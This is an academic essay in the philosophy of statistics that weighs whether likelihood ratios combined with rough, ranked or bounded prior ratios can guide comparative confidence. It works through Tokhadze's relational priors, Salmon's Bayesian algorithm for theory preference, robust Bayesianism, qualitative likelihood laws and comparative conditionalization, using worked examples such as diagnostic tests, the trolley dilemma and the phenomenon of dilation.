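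## Is a rough comparison of priors enough to guide comparative confidence?

A threshold that varies between pairs of hypotheses gives no guidance until someone sets it, and Tokhadze proposes setting it from the prior ratio. Scientists would estimate this ratio directly by comparing the two hypotheses, without assigning a prior to either. If they can do so on grounds that other scientists share, they can say which hypothesis is more probable without relying on anyone's subjective prior.

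For A to end up more plausible than B, the likelihood ratio only has to exceed the reciprocal of the prior ratio. If A was a fifth as plausible as B before the evidence, the evidence must favour A by more than 5 to 1. Tokhadze calls a direct comparison of two hypotheses before the evidence a relational prior. A non-relational prior is a probability for one hypothesis on its own, either exact, such as 0.6, or rough, such as somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. The relational prior contains less information, since a prior ratio of 1 fits two priors of 0.4 or two priors of one in a million.

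Tokhadze offers only comparative verdicts and thinks these suit science, where tests usually compare rival hypotheses. A biologist may conclude that a change in a population's genes is probably due to random drift rather than natural selection. Tokhadze finds this kind of judgement less problematic than assigning drift a probability of its own.

### Two islanders

The strongest case for the proposal is the island where nobody has counted cases of Eve's skin disease. Eve tests positive, and her neighbour Adam tests negative. The two hypotheses to compare are that only Eve is ill and that only Adam is. If a fraction p of the islanders have the disease and cases are independent, each hypothesis has a prior of p(1 − p), so their prior ratio is exactly 1, whatever p is.

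The test is right 95 per cent of the time for ill and healthy people alike. If only Eve is ill, the test was right twice, with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If only Adam is ill, it was wrong twice, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The likelihood ratio is 361, so "only Eve is ill" is 361 times as probable as "only Adam is ill". The doctor can say this without any idea how common the disease is.

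Tokhadze needs the ratio of the priors to have an objective basis even though neither prior does. Here it has one because Eve and Adam belong to the same population. Scientific theories don't obviously belong to a population, so the doctor's reasoning may not carry over to them.

### Salmon and the theories nobody has thought of

Tokhadze takes the method from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who used it to answer the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn had argued that proof cannot settle the choice between two fundamental theories, and some critics took this to mean that science is irrational. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, replied that the judgements of plausibility Kuhn described enter Bayes' theorem as prior probabilities.

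The obstacle was the likelihood of the catch-all, which a Bayesian needs in order to calculate a posterior for any single theory. Salmon thinks estimating this likelihood would mean guessing "the future history of science", because the catch-all includes every theory that anyone will ever propose.

Dividing one theory's posterior by the other's cancels the probability of the evidence. The resulting rule is that someone who prefers theory T₁ should switch to T₂ once the likelihood ratio in favour of T₂ exceeds the prior ratio of T₁ to T₂. If both theories entail the evidence, nobody has a reason to switch.

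A very rough prior ratio is enough when the data strongly favor one hypothesis. In Salmon's example, a coin lands heads 63 times in 100 tosses. Someone who first thought a fair coin ten times as plausible as one biased 60 to 40 toward heads needs a likelihood ratio above 10 to switch to favoring the biased coin, and these tosses give a ratio of about 25. If heads keep coming up at the same rate for 500 tosses, the ratio is about 10 million, and even someone who thought the fair coin a million times as plausible should switch.

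Physics and astronomy are harder, because theories often have no clear likelihoods. On Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the sun, the stars should seem to shift over the course of a year, but the best astronomers saw no shift. Copernicans could answer that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. With this assumption, the theory entails what the astronomers saw, so its likelihood is 1. But the prior now has to cover both the theory and the enormous distance, and people at the time found that distance hard to believe. According to Salmon, one reason was that Christians did not like heaven to be so far away.

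Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the sun circles a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the sun, also entailed that no shift would be seen. Both systems accounted for the phases of Venus that Galileo saw through a telescope. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the choice depended entirely on the prior ratio. Salmon thinks that Tycho's was clearly the best theory available until Newton. That verdict is reasonable given what people knew, but likelihoods played no part in it. Salmon's method lets scientists replace a likelihood they can't estimate with a prior they can argue about, which is an odd thing for a likelihoodist to accept.

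### The switch and the footbridge

Tokhadze's example of a successful comparison comes from neuroscience and involves the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but object to pushing.

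In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered personal and impersonal dilemmas. The researchers were mainly interested in two explanations for why people respond differently to the two kinds. The emotion hypothesis is that personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, provoke more emotional processing. The rule hypothesis is that people apply a single moral rule to both kinds, and the rule gives different answers. One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, roughly that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Personal dilemmas produced relatively more activity in brain regions that psychologists link to automatic emotional responses, and impersonal ones produced more in regions they link to conscious reasoning.

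Tokhadze argues that this pattern is more probable on the emotion hypothesis, because the rule hypothesis doesn't explain why the two dilemmas engage such different processes. Nobody knows the prior of either hypothesis. But Tokhadze thinks we can reasonably accept that the likelihood ratio exceeds the reciprocal of the prior ratio, and concludes that the emotion hypothesis is now more probable.

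Tokhadze doesn't give a figure for either ratio, and the verdict depends on both. Suppose the brain pattern has a probability of 0.8 on the emotion hypothesis. If people who follow a rule would seldom show the pattern, its probability on the rule hypothesis might be 0.1, which makes the likelihood ratio 8. But the thought of pushing a man to his death could upset even someone who decides by a rule, so the probability on the rule hypothesis might instead be 0.4, and the ratio only 2.

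| Prior ratio of emotion to rule | Posterior ratio if the likelihood ratio is 2 | Posterior ratio if it is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Tokhadze's conclusion holds in the top two rows and is false in the last, whichever likelihood is right. In the third row, whether it holds depends on how upsetting people who follow rules find the footbridge case.

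The philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Tokhadze quotes, says that neuroscientists often have no idea how probable a pattern of brain activity would be if the mental process they are interested in were not at work. Tokhadze uses this to explain why the posterior probability of the emotion hypothesis can't be calculated, but it affects the comparison too. If nobody knows how often the emotional regions are active when emotion isn't driving the judgement, nobody knows whether the likelihood ratio is 2 or 8.

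Both hypotheses are also composite. "A single moral rule" covers double effect and any other rule that treats the switch and footbridge cases differently, and "more emotional processing" doesn't fix the probability of any brain scan result. Tokhadze officially sets such hypotheses aside in the argument.

Tokhadze could answer that exact figures aren't necessary. If every plausible version of the emotion hypothesis makes the pattern more probable than every plausible version of the rule hypothesis does, the likelihood ratio is above 1 however we weight the versions. That would be enough to favor the emotion hypothesis if the prior ratio were exactly 1. But Tokhadze requires only that the prior ratio be approximately 1, and if it is 0.7, the likelihood ratio must be above 1.4. A likelihood ratio not far above 1 is therefore useful only to people who know the prior ratio quite precisely.

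### God or many universes

Tokhadze also describes a comparison that fails. According to contemporary physics, stars, planets and life could not have existed if certain constants, such as the mass of the proton, had been slightly different. One explanation is that God chose the constants so that there would be life. Another is that there are a vast number of universes, which together cover most or all possible values of the constants, and that we live in one of the few that allow life. Some philosophers hold that the evidence is about equally probable on both explanations.

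If so, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the posterior ratio is about the same as the prior ratio. John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs, who defend a higher prior for God, call it "quite strange indeed" to suppose that we live in a multiverse. Tokhadze answers that most people who don't believe in God will find a universe with God in it even stranger. There seems to be no neutral way to settle this, so Tokhadze allows that comparative belief in this case may depend on subjective factors. He also allows that there are many such cases in science and philosophy.

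The proposal still stands, since Tokhadze claims only that likelihoods can guide comparative belief in many cases. But the two examples differ less than they seem. People have argued about God and the multiverse in print, so we know they disagree. Tokhadze offers no comparable survey of opinion about emotions and moral rules before 2001, and no argument that the two explanations were equally plausible to begin with.

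How much disagreement about priors matters also depends on the likelihood ratio. If astronomers found something a million times as probable on the multiverse hypothesis as on the God hypothesis, everyone who had thought God less than a million times as plausible as the multiverse would have to prefer the multiverse. If they found something only 1.1 times as probable, almost any disagreement about the priors would prevent a shared verdict. The comparison can therefore be objective if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the differences between reasonable people's priors, and otherwise it can't. The study of ranges of priors addresses when this happens.

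### Likelihoodism or a smaller Bayesianism?

The rule multiplies a likelihood ratio by a prior ratio, so it doesn't use likelihoods alone, and Gandenberger's thesis still stands. Salmon called the same formula a "Bayesian algorithm for theory preference", whereas Tokhadze calls the approach "broadly likelihoodist".

The label can be defended, since likelihoodists such as Sober already accept priors with an empirical basis. Tokhadze wants to avoid only the claim that scientists may assign priors based on their subjective degrees of belief when no empirical priors are available. A prior ratio with an objective basis avoids this claim as well as an objective prior does. For example, the doctor on the island is not being subjective in treating Eve and Adam alike.

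Outside such cases, though, Tokhadze accepts grounds that Sober does not, namely "overall predictive accuracy, simplicity, explanatory scope, fruitfulness, etc.", where fruitfulness is roughly a theory's power to lead to new discoveries. If these are objective enough to support a ratio of priors, then likelihoodists have relaxed their standard for priors, and they disagree with Bayesians mostly about how far to relax it. A Bayesian who bases priors on simplicity and scope is doing much the same thing, but has to defend one more number.

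### Past success and simplicity

Three of the four grounds on Tokhadze's list may already be part of the evidence. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) sorts Kuhn's five marks of a good theory into those that affect its likelihoods and those that affect its prior. Accuracy, scope and fruitfulness affect the likelihoods, since a false theory would be unlikely to predict so many results so well. Simplicity and consistency with accepted theories affect the prior. In his other 1990 paper, Salmon leaves scope out of confirmation altogether, because he holds that wider scope makes a theory more informative, not better confirmed.

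To see why the sorting matters, take two theories that have faced two earlier experiments, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 5 in favour of A. A new experiment favours A by 3. The prior ratio for the new experiment includes A's past success, so it is the initial ratio times 20, and the posterior ratio is the initial ratio times 60:

| Initial ratio of A to B | Ratio before the new experiment | Ratio after it |
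|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Everyone in the table accepts the results of all three experiments, but the person in the last row should still think B about 17 times as probable as A. A theory's past success changes the probability ratio but can't supply the starting ratio, and it should be counted only once. If scientists raise the prior ratio by a factor of 20 because of A's past success, and then include the same experiments in the likelihood ratio for their total evidence, they multiply by 400 instead of 20.

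Simplicity might supply the starting point, and scientists sometimes agree about it. Salmon describes an argument, older than Newton, that gravity should weaken with the square of distance. If the force spreads evenly from a particle in all directions, it covers a sphere whose surface area grows with the square of the radius. Every competent physicist of the time accepted the geometry, so they had a shared reason to find an inverse-square law more plausible than an inverse-cube law. But this reason depends on an accepted theory of space, much as Sober's prior for a child's genes depends on Mendel's theory.

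Simplicity in general is less reliable. Salmon reports that as the number of types of quark has grown, physicists have found it less plausible that quarks are fundamental constituents of matter. Archaeologists studying why people left a large settlement at Grasshopper, Arizona, near the end of the fourteenth century would reject an explanation that mentioned only drought, because it is too simple. Salmon concludes that specialists must judge how much simplicity suits their field. He hopes to make this judgment objective by treating priors as estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind have succeeded. But he concedes that such an estimate draws on far more experience than anyone can spell out and is "a subjective judgment".

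Such an estimate has an advantage for comparisons. If two hypotheses belong to the same kind, they have the same success rate, so their prior ratio is 1 even if nobody knows the rate, as with Eve and Adam. But scientists have to decide which kind to use, and any two hypotheses are alike in some respects and different in others. The two explanations of the trolley dilemmas are both proposals about moral psychology by serious researchers, so their priors are equal if they are classified that way. Yet one is also a claim about emotion and the other a claim about rules, and these two kinds of claim may have quite different success rates.

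Treating rivals as equally plausible can also lead to a contradiction. Someone who finds the emotion hypothesis about as plausible as the rule hypothesis may also find it about as plausible as double effect alone, and as each of four other rules that would fit. If the five rules exclude one another, the rule hypothesis is then at least five times as plausible as the emotion hypothesis, so a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of emotion isn't enough to make it the more plausible. This is the old problem with the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how the hypotheses are listed. Restricting the principle to pairs doesn't solve it, since the answer still depends on whether we compare emotion with one rule or with all of them.

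*There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* argues against empiricism, the view that observation alone can justify claims about the world. How far evidence supports a theory depends on a prior distribution, which needs its own justification. For Tokhadze's purposes, the same holds for an initial ratio of priors. Likelihoodists who want such a ratio for fundamental theories must either accept some reason for it that doesn't come from evidence or admit that it is personal.

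Salmon would reply that the priors of serious rivals aren't very far apart. He cites the philosopher Abner Shimony, who thought that experience teaches us to avoid extreme priors. Serious scientists' proposals sometimes succeed, so their priors shouldn't be close to zero, but science is hard, so they shouldn't be high either. This doesn't give an exact ratio of priors, but it makes a ratio of 1/1,000 between two respectable theories look unreasonable. A likelihood ratio of 10 million for a biased coin would then settle which hypothesis every reasonable person should favor, while a ratio of 2 from a brain scan would not.

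### The number that a ratio leaves out

If the hypotheses under comparison are the only possibilities, the ratios of their priors determine the priors themselves, because the priors must add up to 1. For example, three theories with priors in the ratio 2:1:1 must have priors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The distinction between relational and non-relational priors then makes no practical difference, because anyone who knows the first can calculate the second.

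Once we add a catch-all, the same ratios fit many different priors:

| Prior of the catch-all | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With three theories, A, B and C, and a catch-all, a Bayesian must choose three priors, and the fourth follows because all four sum to 1. Someone who compares only the theories must choose two ratios, A to B and B to C. However many theories there are, comparing only the theories avoids just one prior, the one for the catch-all, along with the likelihood of each new piece of evidence on the catch-all.

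This may be the most useful number to leave out. In a discussion with Savage published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), Barnard argued that probabilities add up to 1 only if we have counted every possibility, and that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Titelbaum points out exceptions, in which a hypothesis belongs to a finite set that covers all the possibilities, so we do know what follows if it is false. This is true of a hypothesis about which coin was drawn from a bag of known coins, but not of a theory of gravity.

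Leaving out the catch-all does not settle the remaining ratios, however. Physicists who disagree about whether A is twice or a tenth as plausible as B still disagree after they agree to ignore all other theories. A Bayesian who wants only to compare two theories can also leave out the catch-all by using the ratio form of Bayes's theorem, as Salmon did.

On the island, "only Eve is ill" and "only Adam is ill" have equal priors whatever the unknown prevalence p is. But the catch-all contains two other possibilities, that both are ill and that neither is, with priors of p² and (1 − p)². The doctor could ignore p only by ignoring those two possibilities.

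### More probable and still improbable

This is why the doctor still can't tell Eve whether she is ill. If half of the islanders have the disease, "only Eve is ill" has a probability of about 90 per cent after the two tests. If one islander in 10,000 has it, the probability is about 0.19 per cent. In both cases "only Eve is ill" is 361 times as probable as "only Adam is ill".

Evidence can even favour a hypothesis over its rival while making it less probable. Suppose the emotion and rule hypotheses each have a prior of 0.1, and all other explanations share the remaining 0.8. If the brain scans have a probability of 0.6 given the emotion hypothesis, 0.2 given the rule hypothesis and 0.7 on average given the others, they favour the emotion hypothesis over the rule hypothesis by 3 to 1. But the probability of the emotion hypothesis falls from 10 per cent to about 9.4, because the scans fit the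 other explanations better. Tokhadze grants that some alternative may predict the evidence far better than the emotion hypothesis does. The scans would still favour emotion over rules, but a newspaper would be wrong to report this as "emotions drive our moral judgements".

John Earman, who had his own doubts about Bayesianism, criticised Salmon in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Bayesian decision theory weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, and Earman asked how anyone could do this with only the ratio of two probabilities. Tokhadze notes that this objection resembles Gandenberger's complaint about likelihoodism. Salmon's formula thus gives a Bayesian too little information to make decisions, yet it still includes a ratio of priors, which a strict likelihoodist would not allow.

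Some decisions need only a ratio. If the doctor has a single dose of a drug and must give it to either Eve or Adam, Eve should get it, provided that both stand to gain or lose the same amounts. A laboratory that must pursue one of two theories can also choose without knowing how probable each one is. Suppose that a theory is worth pursuing only if it is true, and that B would be worth five times as much as A. The laboratory should then pursue A if it is more than five times as probable as B. The size of the posterior ratio matters here, so it isn't enough to judge that A is more probable.

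Neither the doctor nor the laboratory can use a ratio to decide whether to do nothing. If the drug harms healthy people, the doctor needs to know how probable it is that Eve is ill, and the ratio of 361 doesn't give that probability. Likewise, a laboratory that could save its money needs to know whether either theory has a reasonable chance of being true.

Salmon could answer Earman with a point he takes from Kuhn, that scientists never completely abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it. If that is right, choosing neither theory is seldom an option in a mature science, and the comparison is all that scientists need. Salmon says that his formula compares theories "with regard to their present merits" and doesn't predict which of them will survive.

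Salmon's own history of optics shows the problem with stopping there. In the 1830s the Scottish physicist David Brewster still preferred the particle theory of light, though he admitted that the wave theory explained and predicted far more. One of his reasons was his discovery that some gases block light of one particular colour but let through light of almost exactly the same colour. He couldn't see how waves would do this, but neither side had an explanation. With hindsight, Salmon says, the catch-all was looking very strong, because the dark lines that the gases left in the spectrum were closely connected with the problem of why atoms are stable, which helped to overthrow classical physics. Physicists who asked only whether waves were more probable than particles couldn't tell from the answer that both theories were in trouble.

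## What follows when priors are only ranked or only bounded?

Scientists who can't estimate Tokhadze's prior ratio may still be sure that A is at least a tenth as plausible as B, or only that B is more plausible than A. How much this helps depends on what they want to agree about. If the evidence is more probable on A than on B, the likelihood ratio is above 1 and everyone's odds move towards A. But people who started with a strong preference for B may still think B more probable.

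### When a bound is enough

Eve's positive test favoured illness by 19 to 1. Suppose that nobody on her island has counted cases, but the health workers are sure that at least one islander in 11 has the disease. The odds that Eve is ill were then at least 1 to 10 before the test, so they are at least 19 to 10 after it. She is probably ill, even though the exact prevalence is unknown. Now suppose the health workers are sure only that at least one islander in 51 has the disease. The odds after the test are then at least 19 to 50, which doesn't settle whether Eve is probably ill. The true prevalence could be above or below one in 20, the level at which a positive test would leave her equally likely to be ill or healthy.

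The same arithmetic works for any two hypotheses, A and B. If the likelihood ratio of A to B times the lowest possible prior ratio is above 1, everyone should consider A more probable. If the likelihood ratio times the highest possible prior ratio is below 1, everyone should consider B more probable. Otherwise, the bounds don't settle which is more probable. The right-hand column below is for two independent positive tests, which together have a likelihood ratio of 361.

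| What people know about the prior ratio of A to B | Posterior ratio after 19 | Posterior ratio after 361 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1/10 | At least 1.9, so A is ahead | At least 36, so A is ahead |
| At least 1/50 | At least 0.38, so open | At least 7.2, so A is ahead |
| Between 1/1,000 and 1/50 | 0.019 to 0.38, so B is ahead | 0.36 to 7.2, so open |
| Nothing | Open | Open |

In the third row, the highest possible ratio is 20 times the lowest both before and after the tests, because evidence multiplies both ends of the range by the same number. Evidence ends a disagreement about which hypothesis is more probable when it moves the whole range past 1. With enough evidence, people will also end up with nearly the same probabilities, since odds of 1,000 to 1 and 20,000 to 1 both mean more than 99.9 per cent.

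In the last row, no finite likelihood ratio is enough, so someone who claims to know nothing about the prior ratio can't reach a comparative verdict by gathering more evidence of this kind.

### Conclusions that hold for every permissible prior

Statisticians can rarely find out a client's exact prior, so those who practise robust Bayesian analysis look for recommendations that are good, or nearly so, on every prior the client might have. In *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020) turned this practice into a theory of evidence they call robust Bayesianism. According to the theory, evidence is whatever makes everyone with a permissible prior more confident in one hypothesis relative to another. Which priors are permissible depends on the setting. Background science may exclude some, and a court may require jurors to start with a high probability that the defendant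 is innocent.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the choice. A coin lands heads eight times in ten, and the question is whether it is biased towards heads. Suppose the permissible priors are a certain set of fairly spread-out ones, none of which leans towards heads. At one end of the set, a person starts out thinking it 50 per cent probable that the coin favours heads and ends at about 95 per cent. At the other end, a person starts at 12.5 per cent and ends at about 87 per cent. Every prior in the set leads to greater confidence that the coin favours heads.

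But if the set also includes people who are almost certain that the coin lands heads about 98 per cent of the time, its members no longer all agree that eight heads in ten favour a bias towards heads. A fair coin is more likely to give exactly eight heads in ten than a coin that almost always lands heads. For these people, the result therefore roughly doubles the probability that the coin does not favour heads, though only from about 6 in 10¹⁷ to 11 in 10¹⁷.

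This happens because "biased towards heads" is a composite hypothesis. For simple hypotheses, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf proved that likelihoods alone determine what all Bayesians agree about, even if every possible prior is permissible. Their illustration compares outcomes from two experiments:

| Outcome | Probability on A | Probability on B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, outcome x | 0.423 | 0.039 | 10.8 |
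| Experiment 1, outcome y | 0.564 | 0.052 | 10.8 |
| Experiment 2, outcome z | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |

Imagine all the Bayesians who have ruled out neither A nor B, and suppose they learn that one of the two is true. Each main likelihoodist principle then corresponds to something on which they are unanimous:

- **The weak law of likelihood.** An outcome is more probable on A than on B exactly when learning it would make all of them more confident in A.
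- **The strong law.** Outcome z has a higher likelihood ratio than x exactly when all of them would be more confident in A after z than after x.
- **The likelihood principle.** Outcomes x and y have proportional likelihoods across all the hypotheses exactly when every Bayesian would have the same posteriors after either.

The supposition that one of the two hypotheses being compared is true matters. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* describes a white metal object, found near a tin mine, that burns with a bluish-white flame. Cerium burns blue and cadmium burns red, so the flame favours cerium over cadmium. Yet most people who saw the flame would become more confident that the object is tin.

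The results for simple hypotheses follow almost directly from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, since everyone multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio. The results for composite hypotheses are more useful, because they cover some cases in which likelihoodists would otherwise need weights. If every prior is permissible, a Bayesian can put nearly all of A's probability on its worst-fitting member and nearly all of B's on its best-fitting member. All Bayesians therefore agree that the evidence favours A over B only if the worst-fitting member of A fits better than the best-fitting member of B.

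For seven heads in ten tosses, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 passes this test against the hypothesis that it is 0.5 or 0.9. The lowest likelihood under the first hypothesis is 0.201, and the highest under the second is 0.117, so the data favour the first however anyone weights the individual chances. The first hypothesis fails the test against the hypothesis that the chance is 0.5 or 0.65, because 0.65 has a likelihood of 0.252, which is above 0.201. Comparing only the best-fitting members would still favour the first hypothesis, by 0.267 to 0.252, but someone who thinks that 0.8 and 0.65 are the only serious possibilities would rightly become more confident in the hypothesis that includes 0.65. *QUOL* raises this objection to the rule of comparing best-fitting members.

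These theorems describe how confidence changes but don't limit where it ends up. A group of Bayesians may all agree that z supports A more strongly than x does, while half of them still think B is more probable after seeing z.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf suspect that the strong law seems plausible only because it coincides with this kind of unanimity. The equivalence doesn't show that they are right, since a likelihoodist can reply that Bayesians agree because the likelihood ratio measures the evidence correctly. They therefore look at cases without numerical probabilities, where the two explanations have different implications.

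### Evidence without numbers

In 1610 Galileo saw four objects moving along with Jupiter and took this as evidence that they orbited it. He had no way to count how often four objects that don't orbit Jupiter would appear in those positions. So nobody had grounds for an exact likelihood on either hypothesis, but people could reasonably agree that the observations were more probable if the objects orbited Jupiter. Similarly, interviewers who give applicants a new programming task may disagree about how often a qualified applicant would complete it, but still agree that a qualified applicant is more likely to do so than an unqualified one.

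Mayo-Wilson and Saraf replace probabilities with two rankings. One ranks how likely outcomes are on each simple hypothesis, and everybody shares it. The other ranks a particular person's confidence in hypotheses and outcomes. Both must obey a few axioms, such as transitivity and a rule for combining comparisons of separate possibilities. These axioms are weak enough that a ranking can satisfy them even if no probabilities would reproduce it.

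Mayo-Wilson and Saraf's qualitative law of likelihood is that E favours A over B if E is more likely on A than on B, where "more likely" is a comparison without numerical probabilities. Their first theorem is that, for simple hypotheses, this holds exactly when everyone whose ranking obeys the axioms would become more confident in A on learning E, given that A or B is true. The theorem extends to composite hypotheses with finitely many members. If E is at least as likely on every member of A as on any member of B, nobody's confidence in A should fall. The converse, that nobody's confidence should fall only if this condition holds, depends on an assumption that they believe follows from the axioms but haven't proved.

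The likelihood principle also has a counterpart without numerical probabilities, which can be stated using Birnbaum's device of a randomly chosen experiment. It implies that many stopping rules remain irrelevant. People who rank their opinions consistently should draw the same conclusions from the same sequence of coin tosses, whether the plan was to toss ten times or to continue until the third tail. Since this holds even for people who have no probabilities, frequentists who reject it can't attribute it to the Bayesian's prior.

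The strong law doesn't survive. To prove this, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf imagine that someone draws balls, with replacement, from one of two urns that hold 200 balls each. In a second version of the experiment, urn 2 has slightly different contents:

| | Red | White | Cobalt | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1, both versions | 2 | 1 | 100 | 97 |
| Urn 2, first version | 20 | 9 | 100 | 71 |
| Urn 2, second version | 20 | 11 | 100 | 69 |

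Someone who ranks only the red and white draws will get the same list in both versions. From least to most likely, the draws are white from urn 1, red from urn 1, white from urn 2 and red from urn 2. But a red ball favours urn 2 by 10 to 1 in both versions, while a white ball favours it by 9 to 1 in the first version and 11 to 1 in the second. Red is the stronger evidence for urn 2 in the first version and white is in the second, so the list can't determine which is stronger.

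Half the balls in each urn are cobalt, so drawing a cobalt ball second works like a fair coin landing heads. If the balls come from urn 1, "red, then cobalt" is exactly as likely as "white". If they come from urn 2, "red, then cobalt" is more likely than "white" in the first version and less likely in the second. Someone who knows how the probabilities of these two results compare can therefore tell which colour is the stronger evidence. But cobalt may never be drawn, and Royall and Birnbaum both held that unobserved outcomes are irrelevant to the strength of evidence.

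Mayo-Wilson and Saraf began the project thinking likelihoodism was the most plausible theory of statistical evidence, but results like this helped change their minds. They now suggest that its appeal may be an artefact of models in which hypotheses assign exact probabilities. That seems too harsh on likelihoodists who always restricted the law to such hypotheses. But it does count against using the strong law as a general account of scientific evidence, because Galileo's evidence was good even though people could not have agreed on a likelihood ratio for it.

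Mayo-Wilson and Saraf revised the paper in October 2022, but Mayo-Wilson's *Publications*, a list that includes work from 2025, still gives it as an unpublished manuscript. In the first version, *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020) noted that the framework requires complete rankings, meaning that a person must always judge one of two propositions more probable or judge them equally probable. They thought it more realistic to allow a person to have no view, and left open how many of their results would still hold.

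### What a ranking settles

If someone can only rank the hypotheses, the effect of evidence depends on which one they ranked higher. Suppose they thought A at least as plausible as B, and evidence E is more likely on A than on B. Then "A and E" must be more probable than "B and E", so A ranks higher once they learn E. This reasoning needs no numbers, and one of the axioms allows the same step for people who have only rankings.

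Now suppose they thought B more plausible, and E is more likely on A. The prior ranking favours B and the evidence favours A, and nothing in the rankings shows which matters more. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf make the point with a single toss of a coin that lands heads:

| | Prior of A | Prior of B | P(heads given A) | P(heads given B) | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, strong evidence | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
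| Strong preference, weak evidence | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

In both rows, B is more probable beforehand, heads are more likely on A, and the rankings of the two outcomes on the two hypotheses are identical. A ends up almost certain in the first row and almost certainly false in the second.

So a ranking of priors is enough for a likelihoodist when the rivals started level, like Eve and Adam, or when the evidence supports what people already found more plausible. But it isn't enough when a surprising new theory explains something that the accepted theory doesn't, which is when scientists most want to know whether to change their minds. More evidence of the same kind may not help much. A hundred independent results, each 1 per cent more probable on the new theory than on the old one, multiply the new theory's odds against the old one by only about 2.7.

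A person can draw stronger conclusions from rankings that include tosses of a fair coin, as the cobalt balls example suggests. Suppose they think A at least as probable as "B is true and this coin will land heads three times in a row". That combination is an eighth as probable as B, so their prior ratio of A to B is at least 1/8. Suppose they also think E is less likely on B than "E, and then four heads in a row" is on A. The likelihood ratio of A to B is then above 16, so given E, A is more than twice as probable as B. They have reached this conclusion without stating a probability for A, B or E, but their first comparison did bound the prior ratio.

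### Comparative conditionalization

Concluding that A is ahead once someone learns E requires a rule for updating comparative confidence. Bayesians who have numerical probabilities replace P(A) with P(A|E). In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern use a rule that doesn't need numbers, which they call comparative conditionalization. After learning E, you should be at least as confident in A as in B if and only if, before learning E, you were at least as confident in "A and E" as in "B and E".

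Suppose a commuter thinks the bus is more likely to be late than the train, but thinks "snow and a late train" is more likely than "snow and a late bus". If she then learns only that it has snowed, she should think the train is more likely to be late than the bus. She can now rule out every possibility without snow, but she has no reason to change how she compares those that remain. In all of those it has snowed, so comparing a late train with a late bus is now the same as comparing "snow and a late train" with "snow and a late bus".

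For people with probabilities, the rule gives the same comparisons as Bayes' theorem, because P(A|E) and P(B|E) are P(A and E) and P(B and E), each divided by P(E). Eva and Stern point out that several theories that don't use probabilities also lead to the rule. They also cite Eva's argument that people who break it will accept a series of bets that is bound to lose money. Another advantage over frameworks that require complete rankings is that the rule doesn't require an opinion about every pair of propositions.

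However, it can only carry over comparisons a person has already made. Someone who ranked B above A, and knows only that E is more likely on A than on B, may have no view on how "A and E" compares with "B and E". They would then have no view on how A compares with B after learning E, although they had one before.

This needn't happen every time. If E is more likely on A, then the absence of E is more likely on B, so finding E absent would have left B ahead. But in some situations a person will lose an opinion whatever they learn.

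### When evidence makes opinions less definite

Eva and Stern discuss a case from Roger White. Coin 1 has heads and tails and is fair. Coin 2 has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias. It seems reasonable to be equally confident in heads and tails, and to have no view on black and grey. These attitudes differ because the first rests on evidence that the coin is fair and the second on a lack of evidence.

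Some philosophers represent the difference by describing a person's confidence with a set of probability functions instead of one. Every function in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5, but for every number from 0 to 1, some function gives black that probability. The person counts as more confident in one proposition than another only if every function makes the first more probable. Robust Bayesianism uses the same mathematics, but its set represents many people's priors instead of one person's.

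Someone now tosses both coins out of your sight and tells you one of two things: either the coins "match", meaning heads with black or tails with grey, or they don't. Suppose they match. If a function gives black a probability of 0.9, and treats the tosses as independent, it now gives heads a probability of:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A function that gave black a probability of 0.2 now gives heads a probability of 0.2. The probability of heads was exactly 0.5 and now ranges from 0 to 1. If you learn instead that the coins don't match, a function that gave black 0.9 gives heads 0.1, and the range is again 0 to 1. You knew from the start that this would happen whichever report you got. Philosophers call this dilation, and many have taken it as a reason to reject sets of probabilities.

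This happens because the report has no definite likelihood on either hypothesis. If coin 1 landed heads, the coins match only if coin 2 landed black, so the probability of a match is the chance of black. If coin 1 landed tails, it is the chance of grey. The likelihood ratio of heads to tails is therefore the chance of black divided by the chance of grey, which could be any number. When two exhaustive hypotheses have definite likelihoods, this can't happen, because the evidence moves both ends of a range in the same direction. On the island, for example, if the prevalence is between one in 10,000 and one in ten, a positive test moves the range for Eve from 0.01–10 per cent to 0.19–68 per cent. The new range is much wider, but both its ends are higher. A negative test would have lowered both ends and narrowed the range.

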